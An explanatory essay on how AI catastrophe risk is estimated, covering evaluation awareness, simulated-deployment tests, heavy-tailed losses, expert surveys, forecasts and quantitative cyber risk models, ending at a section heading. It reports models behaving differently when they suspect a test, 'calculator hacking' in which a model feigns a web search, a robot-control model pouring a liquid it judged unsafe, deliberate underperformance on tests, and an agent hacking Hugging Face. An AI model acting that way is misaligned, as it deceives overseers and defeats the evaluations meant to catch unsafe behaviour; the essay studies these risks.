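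In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. The model labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each type of conventional test as tests, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. The test transcripts often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

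A model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted. On alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended, GPT-5.2 raised the possibility that it was being tested, without being asked, in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs. In real conversations, it did so 0.018% of the time.

The best evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour comes from an experiment that altered the model's reasoning. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that when OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, its covert misbehaviour increased. When they inserted reasoning about being in a test, the misbehaviour decreased.

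Observational evidence on whether models act more safely when they suspect a test is less clear. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, compared runs in which a model's written reasoning showed suspicion of a test with runs in which it did not. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the suspicious runs and 39% of the others, and two other open-weight models differed in the same direction. If suspicion caused the caution, a test that the model always recognised would give an unsafe rate of 24%, compared with 39% in real use. But blatantly dangerous tasks may both look more like tests and be easier to refuse, which would produce the same pattern even if suspicion did not change behaviour. *SayDo* found no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes. In one run, a model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated test and should perhaps refuse, but then guessed that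 the testers wanted the liquid poured anyway, and poured it.

Testers can't simply correct for a model's awareness that it is being tested, because nobody can reliably measure that awareness. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports how often a model called Beam says it is in a test, but warns that a model's silence is not evidence that it is unaware. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found that models' scores for recognising tests depend partly on which model wrote the real-use transcripts used for comparison, and that the effect was large enough to change the models' ranking. A question that draws out one model's ability to recognise tests may also give results little better than chance with another. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can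 mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

Williams and colleagues propose building tests from real conversations. They take past ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. GPT-5.2 was far less likely to identify these simulated conversations as tests than it was with other tests. All three of the study's measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their levels in real traffic.

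The simulation predicted the direction of change 84% of the time when the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half. On the types of misbehaviour that a conventional test also covered, it was right 92% of the time, against 54% for that test. But its forecasts of the actual rates for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Its largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the true figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulation and the live service, which better engineering might remove.

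Calculator hacking is also common compared with catastrophic failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million, but it would happen about 100 times a day across a billion daily conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from risky conversations and then correcting the estimated rates for the oversampling. This would help with dangers that already leave some trace in past conversations, but not with those that arise when a new model can do something no earlier user could have asked for.

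### Systems that change before the data come in

Any measured failure rate applies to a model in a particular setting. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that what a frontier model can do depends on its context, its prompts, its tools and the other systems it interacts with. If a bank lets a model that drafts letters also release payments, it changes the risk without changing the model. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly wrote that the reliability of ordinary software could differ greatly from one site to another, and that nobody knew how to convert a figure from one environment into a figure for another.

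Rates of misbehaviour can change quickly. In OpenAI's data, Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more while a single model was in service than between that model and its successor. OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions during that time, which may explain some of the variation. When Williams and colleagues forecast from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Age may not be the only reason, because the people who agreed to share their chats may differ from other users. Still, the older conversations remained informative even after two years.

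This problem is harder for catastrophes, because estimating their probability requires a long record, and a long record is mostly about systems that no longer exist. Suppose the yearly probability of a catastrophe has doubled every year since ChatGPT appeared. Four years without a catastrophe would then rule out only values above about 87% for the latest year, and would rule out nothing for the coming year. The probability could equally be falling as developers fix faults and organisations learn to cope, in which case the record would overstate the danger. Four years without a catastrophe cannot show whether the probability is rising or falling.

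Repairs also make reliability hard to estimate. Most methods for projecting reliability assume that a fix works, or at least that bad fixes average out. Littlewood and Strigini object that in a safety-critical system a bad fix can do unlimited damage, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time without a failure. A developer that ships a new model every few months does not have time for such a run.

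*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar weakness in the standard methods for quantifying cyber risk. Those methods assume human attackers whose habits change slowly, but AI changes what attackers can do, and attackers adapt to the defences they meet.

### Outcomes that nobody has listed

Nuclear engineers also had very few catastrophes to count, so they broke a catastrophe into smaller events that do have a record. The *Reactor Safety Study*, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, starts from an event such as a burst pipe and traces what happens if each successive safety system works or fails. If a pump fails once in 1,000 demands and its backup once in 100, and the two fail independently, engineers can calculate that both fail once in 100,000 demands without having to observe 100,000 burst pipes.

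The method assigns probabilities only to the failure paths that someone has drawn. Jackson and colleagues argue that this is acceptable for a reactor, because its parts are known and its range of operation is limited, but unsuitable for frontier AI, because it does many kinds of task in settings that its makers don't control. An AI system can also fail in ways that hide the failure, so even a path that has already occurred may be missing from the diagram. Assuming that failures are independent is also risky. Butler and Finelli warned that nobody can show by experiment that separately written programs fail independently when failure rates are very low. Kim and colleagues found that different language models make overlapping errors, which suggests that AI systems often won't fail independently.

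*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) sorts catastrophic events into those that people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those nobody has imagined. Events can move from unimagined to imagined, and from either to observed, but never back. The historical record contains only observed events, so an analyst who relies on it will tend to assume that nothing worse can happen.

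They describe losses with a tool that insurers use, the compound Poisson process:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

X(t) is the total loss up to time t, N(t) is the number of events by then, and each Z is the loss from one event. Events arrive at random at an average rate of λ per year, and the time since the last event doesn't affect when the next will come. If ξ is the average loss per event, the expected loss per year is λ × ξ.

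Suppose observed AI incidents happen twice a year and cost $50 million each, an expected loss of $100 million a year. People can also imagine a failure that would happen once a century and cost $100 billion, which adds $1 billion a year. An analyst who counts only past incidents reports $100 million when the total is $1.1 billion. Carpenter and colleagues allow for an analyst who gives some casual thought to imagined events and so counts a fraction π of their risk. The estimate is then too low by (1 − π) × λ × ξ, where λ × ξ is the expected yearly loss from imagined events, here $1 billion. With π at 30%, the analyst reports $400 million and misses $700 million. Unimagined events add an amount that nobody can calculate.

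One proposed remedy is to imagine possible events more systematically. An agency would write a detailed story of one catastrophe, and a separate group of insurance underwriters, whose job is to price risks, would estimate its probability and cost. The agency would add the result to a running total, publish it and write another story. Part of the idea comes from a US terrorism insurance programme, in which the Treasury asks insurers to estimate their losses from a fictional attack. In one such attack, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning.

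It makes sense to have different people write the scenarios and estimate their probability. A writer who has spent weeks on a frightening story is badly placed to judge how likely it is, while an underwriter can say that it would be terrible but will almost certainly never happen. Carpenter and colleagues hope the process will correct panic as well as complacency. A detailed story may also reveal a step at which someone could have intervened, which is useful even if the probability is a guess.

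The Atlanta exercise is a better precedent for estimating the losses from an AI catastrophe than for estimating its probability. The Treasury mainly asks insurers how much they would lose if a bomb went off at a particular corner in Atlanta, and leaves aside how often such bombings happen. Insurers can calculate those losses because they know which buildings and workers they cover nearby. AI underwriters would have to estimate both the losses and the frequency, and nobody has data on the frequency.

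Detail also makes probabilities harder to judge. Every added detail lowers the probability of a story, yet often makes it feel more likely. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983), one group estimated the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that drowns more than 1,000 people, and another estimated the probability of a California earthquake causing such a flood. The second group gave higher estimates. An underwriter who resists this effect will put the chance of a bomb on a particular corner at a particular hour close to zero, but needs the total probability across every city, hour and type of attack. Estimating that total requires deciding how many untold variants each story represents, and *Dark Speculation* leaves open how detailed a story should be to make that possible.

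Carpenter and colleagues prove that the casual analyst's estimate is lower than the one their process produces, but the proof doesn't show that their estimate is closer to the truth. They concede that imagined catastrophes offer no "reality check", and they model the underwriters' mistakes as random errors that average out to zero. If all the underwriters err in the same direction, perhaps because they trained on the same kinds of insurance, another hundred stories won't remove the bias.

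Carpenter and colleagues report no trial of the process, and say the best way to find out whether it is worthless is to try it. They acknowledge that their model ignores the possibility that catastrophes cluster or trigger one another, and that an AI system working against its overseers might choose the actions nobody had written about. The process can reduce the number of unimagined events, but it cannot be used to estimate how many remain. Carpenter and colleagues also name overconfidence as a risk, since someone who has read fifty stories may feel more certain than before that the list is complete.

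### Heavy tails

Even with a complete list of events, the average loss ξ might be impossible to estimate from experience. An average is reliable when no single case can dominate it. Adding the tallest person in the world to a group of a thousand adults barely changes the group's average height, but adding the richest could multiply its average wealth many times. Wealth has a heavy tail, meaning that a few extreme values can account for much of the total.

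The power law that linked different thresholds for deaths is the standard example. Suppose that every AI incident costs at least $1 million and that, with x in millions of dollars,

P(loss > x) = x^(−1.1)

The average loss under this law is $11 million. Only one incident in 2,000 costs more than $1 billion, but those incidents account for half of the expected loss. A record of 100 incidents has a 95% chance of containing none that large. Records without one have an average loss of about $5.5 million, half the true figure, and an analyst could not tell from them that the other half was missing. In the remaining 5% of cases, a single incident of $1 billion or more adds at least $10 million to the average, making it too high.

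When the exponent is 1 or less, a power law has no finite average, and the average of recorded losses tends to rise as the record gets longer. Real losses have an upper limit because the world's wealth and population are finite, but the expected loss then depends on that limit. With an exponent of 0.5, raising the largest possible loss a hundredfold raises the expected loss about tenfold. To estimate the expected loss, analysts would therefore need to know the size of the worst possible event, which they are least likely to have seen.

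Too few AI failures have occurred to show whether their losses follow a power law, but there is reason to suspect they do. Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette (2010), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, found a power-law exponent of about 0.7 for the number of people whose data a breach exposes. AI failures could also spread through shared suppliers and feedback loops, the kind of mechanism that turns a few small faults into very large ones.

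Carpenter and colleagues assume that the average loss is finite. They say their framework can accommodate extreme distributions, but their formulas for the benefit of speculation also use the variance of losses, which is infinite for any power law with an exponent of 2 or less. With tails that heavy, the formulas would not give a usable answer, and a few well-chosen stories about the worst cases might be more useful than a long series about moderate ones.

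### When the analysis itself is wrong

In 1954 American physicists tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that they expected to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly treated one form of lithium in the fuel as inert. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. Any margin of error they put on the yield would have accounted for mistakes in the quantities they had considered, but not for a reaction they had left out.

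Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to allow for such mistakes. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) · P(A) + P(X|not A) · P(not A)

A safety analysis gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe X if its argument A is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a million, but there is a 0.1% chance that the argument is unsound, in which case the risk is 1%. The total risk is then about eleven in a million, of which ten in a million (0.1% × 1%) comes from the possibility that the argument is unsound. Refining the estimate within the same argument would hardly help, since even lowering it to one in a billion would leave a total of about ten in a million.

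The 1% figure for the risk if the safety argument is unsound is open to question. An unsound argument for safety doesn't make a thing dangerous, just as an engineer's arithmetic error doesn't weaken a bridge that is already strong enough. If the risk without the argument is also one in a million, the total stays at one in a million. If it is 10%, the total is about 101 in a million. We can't tell from the formula which figure is right, but a very low estimate needs further reason to believe either that the argument is almost certainly sound or that the danger would be small even if it were not.

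For AI, a 0.1% chance that a safety argument is unsound looks too low. The rule of three holds only if the tests resemble real use, the judge catches the failures and the system stays the same, and each of these assumptions often fails. Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results and had over a million real conversations to work with, but they still missed one rate by a factor of 21. If a safety argument had a 10% chance of being unsound, and the risk in that case were 1%, the total risk would be about one in 1,000, however small the risk calculated in the argument.

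The correction also applies to alarming estimates. Suppose an argument implies a 50% chance of catastrophe but has a 40% chance of being unsound, and the estimate without it would be 1%. The combined estimate is then about 30%. Doubt about an argument, whether alarming or reassuring, moves the estimate toward what a person would have believed without it, and people also disagree about that starting estimate for AI catastrophe.

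## What do existing estimates say, and how far can they be trusted?

Published estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2030 range from 0.01% to more than 20%. Much of this gap is because researchers asked about different events. Some researchers ask experts or practised forecasters for the probability of the whole event. Others break one kind of harm into steps, get an estimate for each step and multiply the results. The steps make the final number easier to trace and challenge, but most of the inputs are still expert opinion.

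### A survey of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues ran the widest-ranging survey of these risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over repeated rounds. This is meant to let them learn from good arguments without deferring to whoever is most senior. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025.

The panel considered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Experts rated only the kinds they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert who thought a catastrophe unlikely but possible might put 5 points on the top level and spread the other 95 among the lower levels. The published probability of catastrophe is the average number of points the experts put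 on the top level.

Experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations take no further measures aimed at AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. With business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. The table shows four of the highest-rated risks.

| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations |
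|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics, such as a race between developers | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |

The intervals show how much the average might shift with a different sample of similar experts. Individual opinions vary more widely than these intervals suggest.

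Mitigation lowered the expected severity of every risk, but five stayed above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). No risk fell below 5%.

The improvement is hard to interpret because Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations in a single sentence. They did so deliberately, fearing that a specific figure, such as a share of national income, would steer the answers. One expert may therefore have pictured companies testing their models more carefully while another pictured binding laws in every major country. The survey also did not ask which measures would work, so a government can learn from it that the experts expect mitigation to help, but not what any particular law would achieve.

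The panel agreed more about who would suffer than about how likely a catastrophe was. It rated AI users and the general public as the most vulnerable groups, and information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors. It assigned most of the responsibility for reducing the risks to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose models.

Some of the results depend on a small or unusual group of people. The team sent 826 trackable invitations, and 163 of the recipients took part. Others came through professional networks or volunteered on a public form, and people who worry about AI are probably more likely to volunteer. Only 34 experts rated environmental harm, while 163 rated the lack of transparency in AI systems. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th in the specialists' severity ratings but eighth when all the experts could choose their top three concerns from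 the full list. The panel answered before an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and some members might answer differently now.

### What the survey's percentages count

A loss of $100 billion was enough to reach the survey's top level of harm, even without a million deaths. The team had raised this threshold from $10 billion after testers in a trial run objected that some harms already exceed that amount every year. A harm of $20 billion a year would reach the new threshold in five years. One panel member argued that the total harm from biased AI decisions in areas such as recruitment, insurance and lending would be hard to keep below $20 billion a year, even with mitigation.

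MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public summary of the survey, notes that most established frameworks for governing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". That is surely right for a 10% chance of a million deaths, but less obviously right for a 10% chance of losing $100 billion, a sum equal to about 0.02% of what the world economy produces in five years. The two frameworks that Saeri and colleagues cite for the comparison concern dams, whose failure can kill people living downstream.

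The 18 risk estimates do not imply that a catastrophe is nearly certain. If each risk had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. But if the other catastrophes happened only in futures where the most likely one did, the chance of at least one would be 21.5%, the highest estimate for any single risk. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this joint probability, and they warn readers not to infer a high one, because the outcomes are probably correlated. The categories also overlap. If an AI system helped someone build a biological weapon, the same deaths could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

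The survey reports means, which a few high answers can raise well above the median, or middle answer. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 90%, the mean is 9.9% but the median is 1%. The survey's experts differed sharply over how much probability to give to catastrophe, so a typical panel member may have given a figure well below the published one.

### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasters have given much lower probabilities to a much worse event. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a US organisation that studies how well people predict, held a tournament on threats to humanity with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people who had done unusually well on earlier forecasting questions. FRI defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity, about 800 million people, within five years. The median superforecaster gave a 0.01% chance that AI would cause one by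 2030, and the median AI expert gave 0.35%. For a catastrophe by 2100, the medians were about 2% and 12%.

The difference in thresholds could explain the whole gap between these figures for 2030 and the results of Saeri and colleagues. Under the power law used earlier, with exponent a, raising the threshold from 1 million deaths to 800 million divides the probability by 800^a. An exponent of about 0.6 would turn 21% into 0.35%, and one of about 1.1 would turn it into 0.01%. Neither exponent is unreasonable, so the survey's experts and the forecasters may hold similar views of the risk. There is no way to check this, because the 21% also includes financial and political catastrophes that kill nobody.

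Saeri and colleagues also say their results agree with those of forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. They cite a question on Metaculus, a forecasting website, about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. This is loose agreement, since 2% and 20% are within an order of magnitude of each other.

If the two groups do disagree, the superforecasters' record is some reason to prefer their lower figures. But that record comes mostly from questions about elections, economies and wars, and they did poorly on questions about AI progress. When FRI reviewed the tournament's short-term questions in 2025, it reported that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both did so that July. FRI also found no clear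 relation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their views about long-term risk, so selecting the most accurate participants would not have settled the disagreement.

Conditional forecasts can be more useful than a single number. In another FRI study, published in 2025, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the yearly chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Their median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when they assumed that AI could match a team of leading virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. When they also assumed safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, it fell to 0.4%.

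Unlike the Delphi panel, these experts knew which capability and remedies they were judging. Anyone can also check whether the assumed capability has arrived. Most expected it after 2030, but tests in 2025 indicated that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it. The 0.3% estimate was therefore out of date almost at once, while the 1.5% estimate remained relevant.

### How to build a risk model

Even a conditional forecast leaves most of the steps between a capability and a harm unstated. In a quantitative risk model, analysts write those steps down and attach a number to each. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) adapts this technique from industries such as nuclear power. SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, led the work.

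Analysts first choose a scenario, which specifies who attacks, whom they attack and how. For cyberattacks, combining the standard lists of attackers, targets and methods gives 560 possibilities. Many are unrealistic, such as an amateur hacker breaking into a well-guarded defence network, and others are near-duplicates, so the analysts kept nine.

For each scenario, they estimate the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that each step of an attempt succeeds, and the damage if all the steps succeed. They first do this for a baseline in which attackers get no real help from AI, drawing on crime statistics and reports of past attacks.

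Next they estimate the uplift, meaning the change that AI makes to each number. There is little direct evidence for this, so they use results on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They show an expert a task and ask, for example, how likely a criminal group would be to succeed in writing the malware if it had access to an AI system that could reliably do that task but nothing harder. They repeat the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which gives a rough curve relating test scores to risk. When a new model comes out, analysts can look up its score on the curve without consulting the experts again.

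In expert elicitation, each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, and a best guess for every question, and then says how confident they are that the truth lies between the two extremes. The experts then discuss and revise their answers. This procedure is meant to counter overconfidence, since people who consider the extremes first tend to give wider ranges.

The final step combines the ranges by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value from each factor's range, with likelier values picked more often, and multiplies the values to get a yearly loss. It repeats this thousands of times. If 5% of the runs produce a loss above $1 billion, the model gives a 5% probability that the expected yearly loss exceeds $1 billion, which is accurate only if the inputs are right.

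A small example shows how the factors combine. Suppose 20 attackers make five attempts a year each, an attempt has to pass through three steps, and each success does $2 million of damage. The expected yearly loss is

actors × attempts × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × loss per success

where each p is the chance that a step succeeds once the earlier ones have. Suppose AI then improves everything except the damage per success.

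| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 20 | 30 | 50% |
| Attempts per actor per year | 5 | 6 | 20% |
| Chance of passing step 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 20% |
| Chance of passing step 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 25% |
| Chance of passing step 3 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 20% |
| Loss per success | $2 million | $2 million | 0% |
| Expected yearly loss | $10 million | $32.4 million | 224% |

The expected loss more than triples, even though no factor rises by more than half. Someone who tested only whether AI helps with step 2 would find a modest effect and might conclude there was little to worry about. The multiplication also helps defenders, because halving the chance of passing any one step would halve the expected loss. They can therefore concentrate on the step that is easiest to block.

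### The cyber results

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to the nine scenarios, which range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In seven of the nine, the estimated yearly damage was higher with the best AI systems of October 2025 than without AI. It was higher still for a hypothetical system that could reliably do every task in the two benchmarks the paper used.

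They found that AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, or the reverse. All four kinds of factor contributed to the increase, so a test that measures only whether AI makes an attack more likely to succeed would miss the effect of more attackers and more attempts. The stages of an attack where AI helped most were breaking into a network, running malicious code there, and doing the final damage, such as encrypting the victim's files.

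The team warns against using its exact numbers to make decisions, and its method supports that caution. Of the 43 cybersecurity experts it approached, nine agreed to take part. They worked on only one scenario, in which a moderately skilled criminal group holds small companies' data to ransom. The scenario has ten factors and five levels of AI capability, so each expert had to make about 50 estimates in each of two rounds, which took weeks or months.

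For the other scenarios, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, give estimates in the roles of five different security specialists. One human expert then checked its estimates for implausible values. Most of the findings about how much AI helps attackers therefore depend on an AI system's estimates.

In the ransomware scenario, the language model's estimates of the chance of passing each step were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70% lower. Because these differences multiply, the increase in total risk implied by the experts' estimates was in some cases more than ten times the increase implied by the language model's. The language model also sometimes predicted less help from a more capable AI system, which makes no sense when that system can do everything the less capable one can.

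The human experts were not entirely consistent either. One estimated that a factor would fall to a third of its baseline value once attackers had AI, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of capability. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts whose best guesses were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they should if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range varied from 0.08, which is almost none, to 0.8. Some experts were confident even though their estimates were far from their colleagues', and nobody knows who was right.

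There is some evidence that expert review catches large errors. While developing the method, Murray and colleagues secretly altered three of the twelve baseline probabilities they gave to a reviewer, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. But this was only one reviewer, and past attacks provide some guide to the baseline probabilities. There is much less evidence for the estimates of AI's effect.

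The cyber work also helps explain the Delphi panel's high figures. Murray and colleagues report estimates that cybercrime causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage a year. If the total is $300 billion and AI adds 7%, the extra damage is $21 billion a year, or more than $100 billion over five years. A 21% chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks might then look low to an expert who adds up losses over the whole period.

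Cybercrime is one of the easier risks to estimate, because there are many past incidents and analysts can express the harm in money. Murray and colleagues think their method could extend to biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control over AI systems. They make no such claim for diffuse harms that build up through cascading effects, such as labour market disruption. Those harms make up a good part of systemic risk, including the slow weakening of institutions that Kasirzadeh describes. They also have no figure for total risk, because their nine detailed scenarios cover only part of what attackers might do.

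### Errors that move together

Errors in a simulation compound if they are linked but partly cancel if they are independent. With independent errors, a run that draws a high number of attackers will often draw a low chance of success, so the product of the two is moderate.

Take the example with AI, where the expected loss is $32.4 million. Suppose the true value of each of the six factors has a 90% chance of lying between two-thirds of its estimate and one and a half times its estimate. If the errors are independent and follow a lognormal distribution, which treats being too high or too low by the same ratio as equally likely, the 90% range for the loss is a factor of

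1.5^√6 ≈ 2.7

either way, or about $12 million to $87 million. If all six errors always go in the same direction, the factor is

1.5^6 ≈ 11.4

and the range is about $3 million to $370 million. The estimates for the separate factors are identical in both cases. Only the assumption about how they are related has changed.

There are good reasons to expect the inputs to be linked. If AI turns out to be better at hacking than the experts think, it will probably be better at several steps at once. Higher success rates would also attract more criminals, an effect that Murray and colleagues acknowledge leaving out. Such links raise the average loss as well as widening the range of possible losses. Suppose two futures are equally likely, one with 20 attackers and a 5% success rate and the other with 40 attackers and a 15% success rate. If each attacker makes one attempt, the expected number of successes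 is 1 in the first and 6 in the second, an average of 3.5. Multiplying the average number of attackers by the average success rate gives only 3.

The SaferAI models include some dependence between factors. Experts estimate the chance of each step assuming the previous one succeeded. Each run of the simulation also takes all its values from a single expert, so if that expert is pessimistic about every factor, the whole run reflects it. But within that expert's ranges, the simulation draws the value of each factor independently.

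Removing that assumption would require experts to estimate 45 pairwise correlations for the ten factors in the ransomware scenario (n factors have n(n − 1)/2 pairs), on top of the 50 values they already provide. Few people have any intuition for whether a correlation is 0.3 or 0.6. Analysts can reduce this work by identifying a shared cause, such as the attacker's skill, and making several factors depend on it.

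All the estimates of AI's effect start from test scores, so an error in the scores could affect every scenario at once. A score may be too low because the testers did not draw out the model's full ability or because the model deliberately underperformed. Murray and colleagues did not include this possibility in their estimates, and they expect that it would outweigh every other source of uncertainty. They also say that their ranges describe uncertainty about the average loss, not the spread of individual losses, so the ranges probably underestimate risk where a few extreme attacks do most of the damage.

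### What an average conceals

Suppose two equally credible models put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and 10%. Their average is 5.05%, which matches neither estimate and comes almost entirely from the higher one. If the lower estimate were ten times smaller, the average would only fall to 5.005%. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean, the square root of the product, which is 1% for the original pair. The choice between two reasonable ways of averaging therefore changes the result by a factor of about five.

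If one model puts the annual probability of catastrophe at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%, a person who thinks each is equally likely to be right, and who has to place a single bet today, should use the average, 5.05%. The 10% model gives only a 35% chance of ten years without a catastrophe, compared with 99% for the other model. After ten such years, the person should therefore lower their confidence in the 10% model from 50% to about 26%, and their overall estimate to about 2.7%. Someone who had kept only the 5.05% average could not make this correction.

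The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks of reading and debate. Over that time, the median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 25% to 20% in the worried group and from 0.1% to 0.12% among the sceptics. The most useful result is that weeks of argument between informed people moved neither side very far. An average of about 10% would hide that result and match hardly anyone's estimate.

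### Should such probabilities guide policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments should not rely on numbers like these. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they explain that an insurer can get a trustworthy probability from past cases, and an astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from the laws of motion and a survey of the sky. Human extinction by AI has no past cases and no such theory, so estimates of its probability rest on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason to give that judgement extra authority because it is expressed as a percentage.

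A good forecasting record is little help with very rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters whose true chance is 0.01%. There is about a 99% chance that none of them will happen. But even if 1% were correct, there would be about a 37% chance that none happened, so a record with no disasters would barely reveal the forecaster's hundredfold error.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on these estimates partly on grounds of legitimacy. They argue that a government that restricts what people may build or publish owes them reasons they can examine, and that experts' feeling that the chance of extinction is 10% is a weak reason. They prefer policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

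The strength of this argument depends on the harm. It is about extinction, where it is hard to answer. It is weaker against the baseline for ransomware, which rests on thousands of real attacks, and somewhat stronger against estimates of how much AI will raise that baseline. The Delphi figures fall in between, because some of the panel's 24 risks, such as fraud, have a long record and others have none.

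Defenders of probabilities reply that governments can't avoid them. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and would halve the yearly chance p of a $100 billion loss. On expected losses alone, it is worth buying if

0.5 × p × $100 billion > $1 billion

which means that p has to be above 2%. A government that rejects the safeguard as too expensive is acting as if p were below 2%, even if no official has ever mentioned a probability. It would be better to state the figure so that others can challenge it. This reply does not make the estimate of p any more reliable, though, and a government may have other reasons for refusing, such as the effect on civil liberties.

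Murray and colleagues also defend explicit numbers on the grounds that they can be shown to be wrong. Almost any outcome would fit a claim that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime, but if a model implies a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly statistics do not move, something in the model needs fixing. One of their ransomware models predicts that once AI can do all the tasks in one of the benchmarks, the number of attacks per criminal group will rise substantially, enough for companies that track such attacks to notice. However, AI capabilities and criminal habits are changing at the same time, so it would be hard to tell which caused the rise.

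Explicit steps also help people find out what they disagree about, even if the final number is inaccurate. If one expert says 1% and another says 20%, they can't tell from those figures alone why they disagree. If they fill in the same model, they may find that they agree about the chance of each step but disagree about how many criminals will try, which police and security companies can investigate.

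Narayanan and Kapoor's critics have a stronger case when a measure is cheap than when it is expensive. If the safeguard cost $20 million a year instead of $1 billion, it would be worth buying at any p above 0.04%. That includes both the 0.1% and the 10% given by the two models, so nobody would have to settle which was right. At $1 billion a year, the break-even point of 2% falls between the two models' estimates, so the decision depends on a number that nobody can estimate well.

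## How does harm from poor design differ from harm from malice?

Harm from poor design is unintended and arises from how people specified, built, tested or deployed a system, whereas harm from malice is intended by someone who uses an AI system to cause it. Victims often can't tell which they have suffered. For example, if a payment screener shared by forty banks freezes everyone's wages on payday, workers miss their rent whether the vendor sent out a faulty update or a blackmailer tampered with the screener.

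Attackers go looking for design flaws that would otherwise cause harm only when something happened to trigger them. An estimate that is accurate for accidents can therefore be far too low for attacks on the same system.

### What the difference changes

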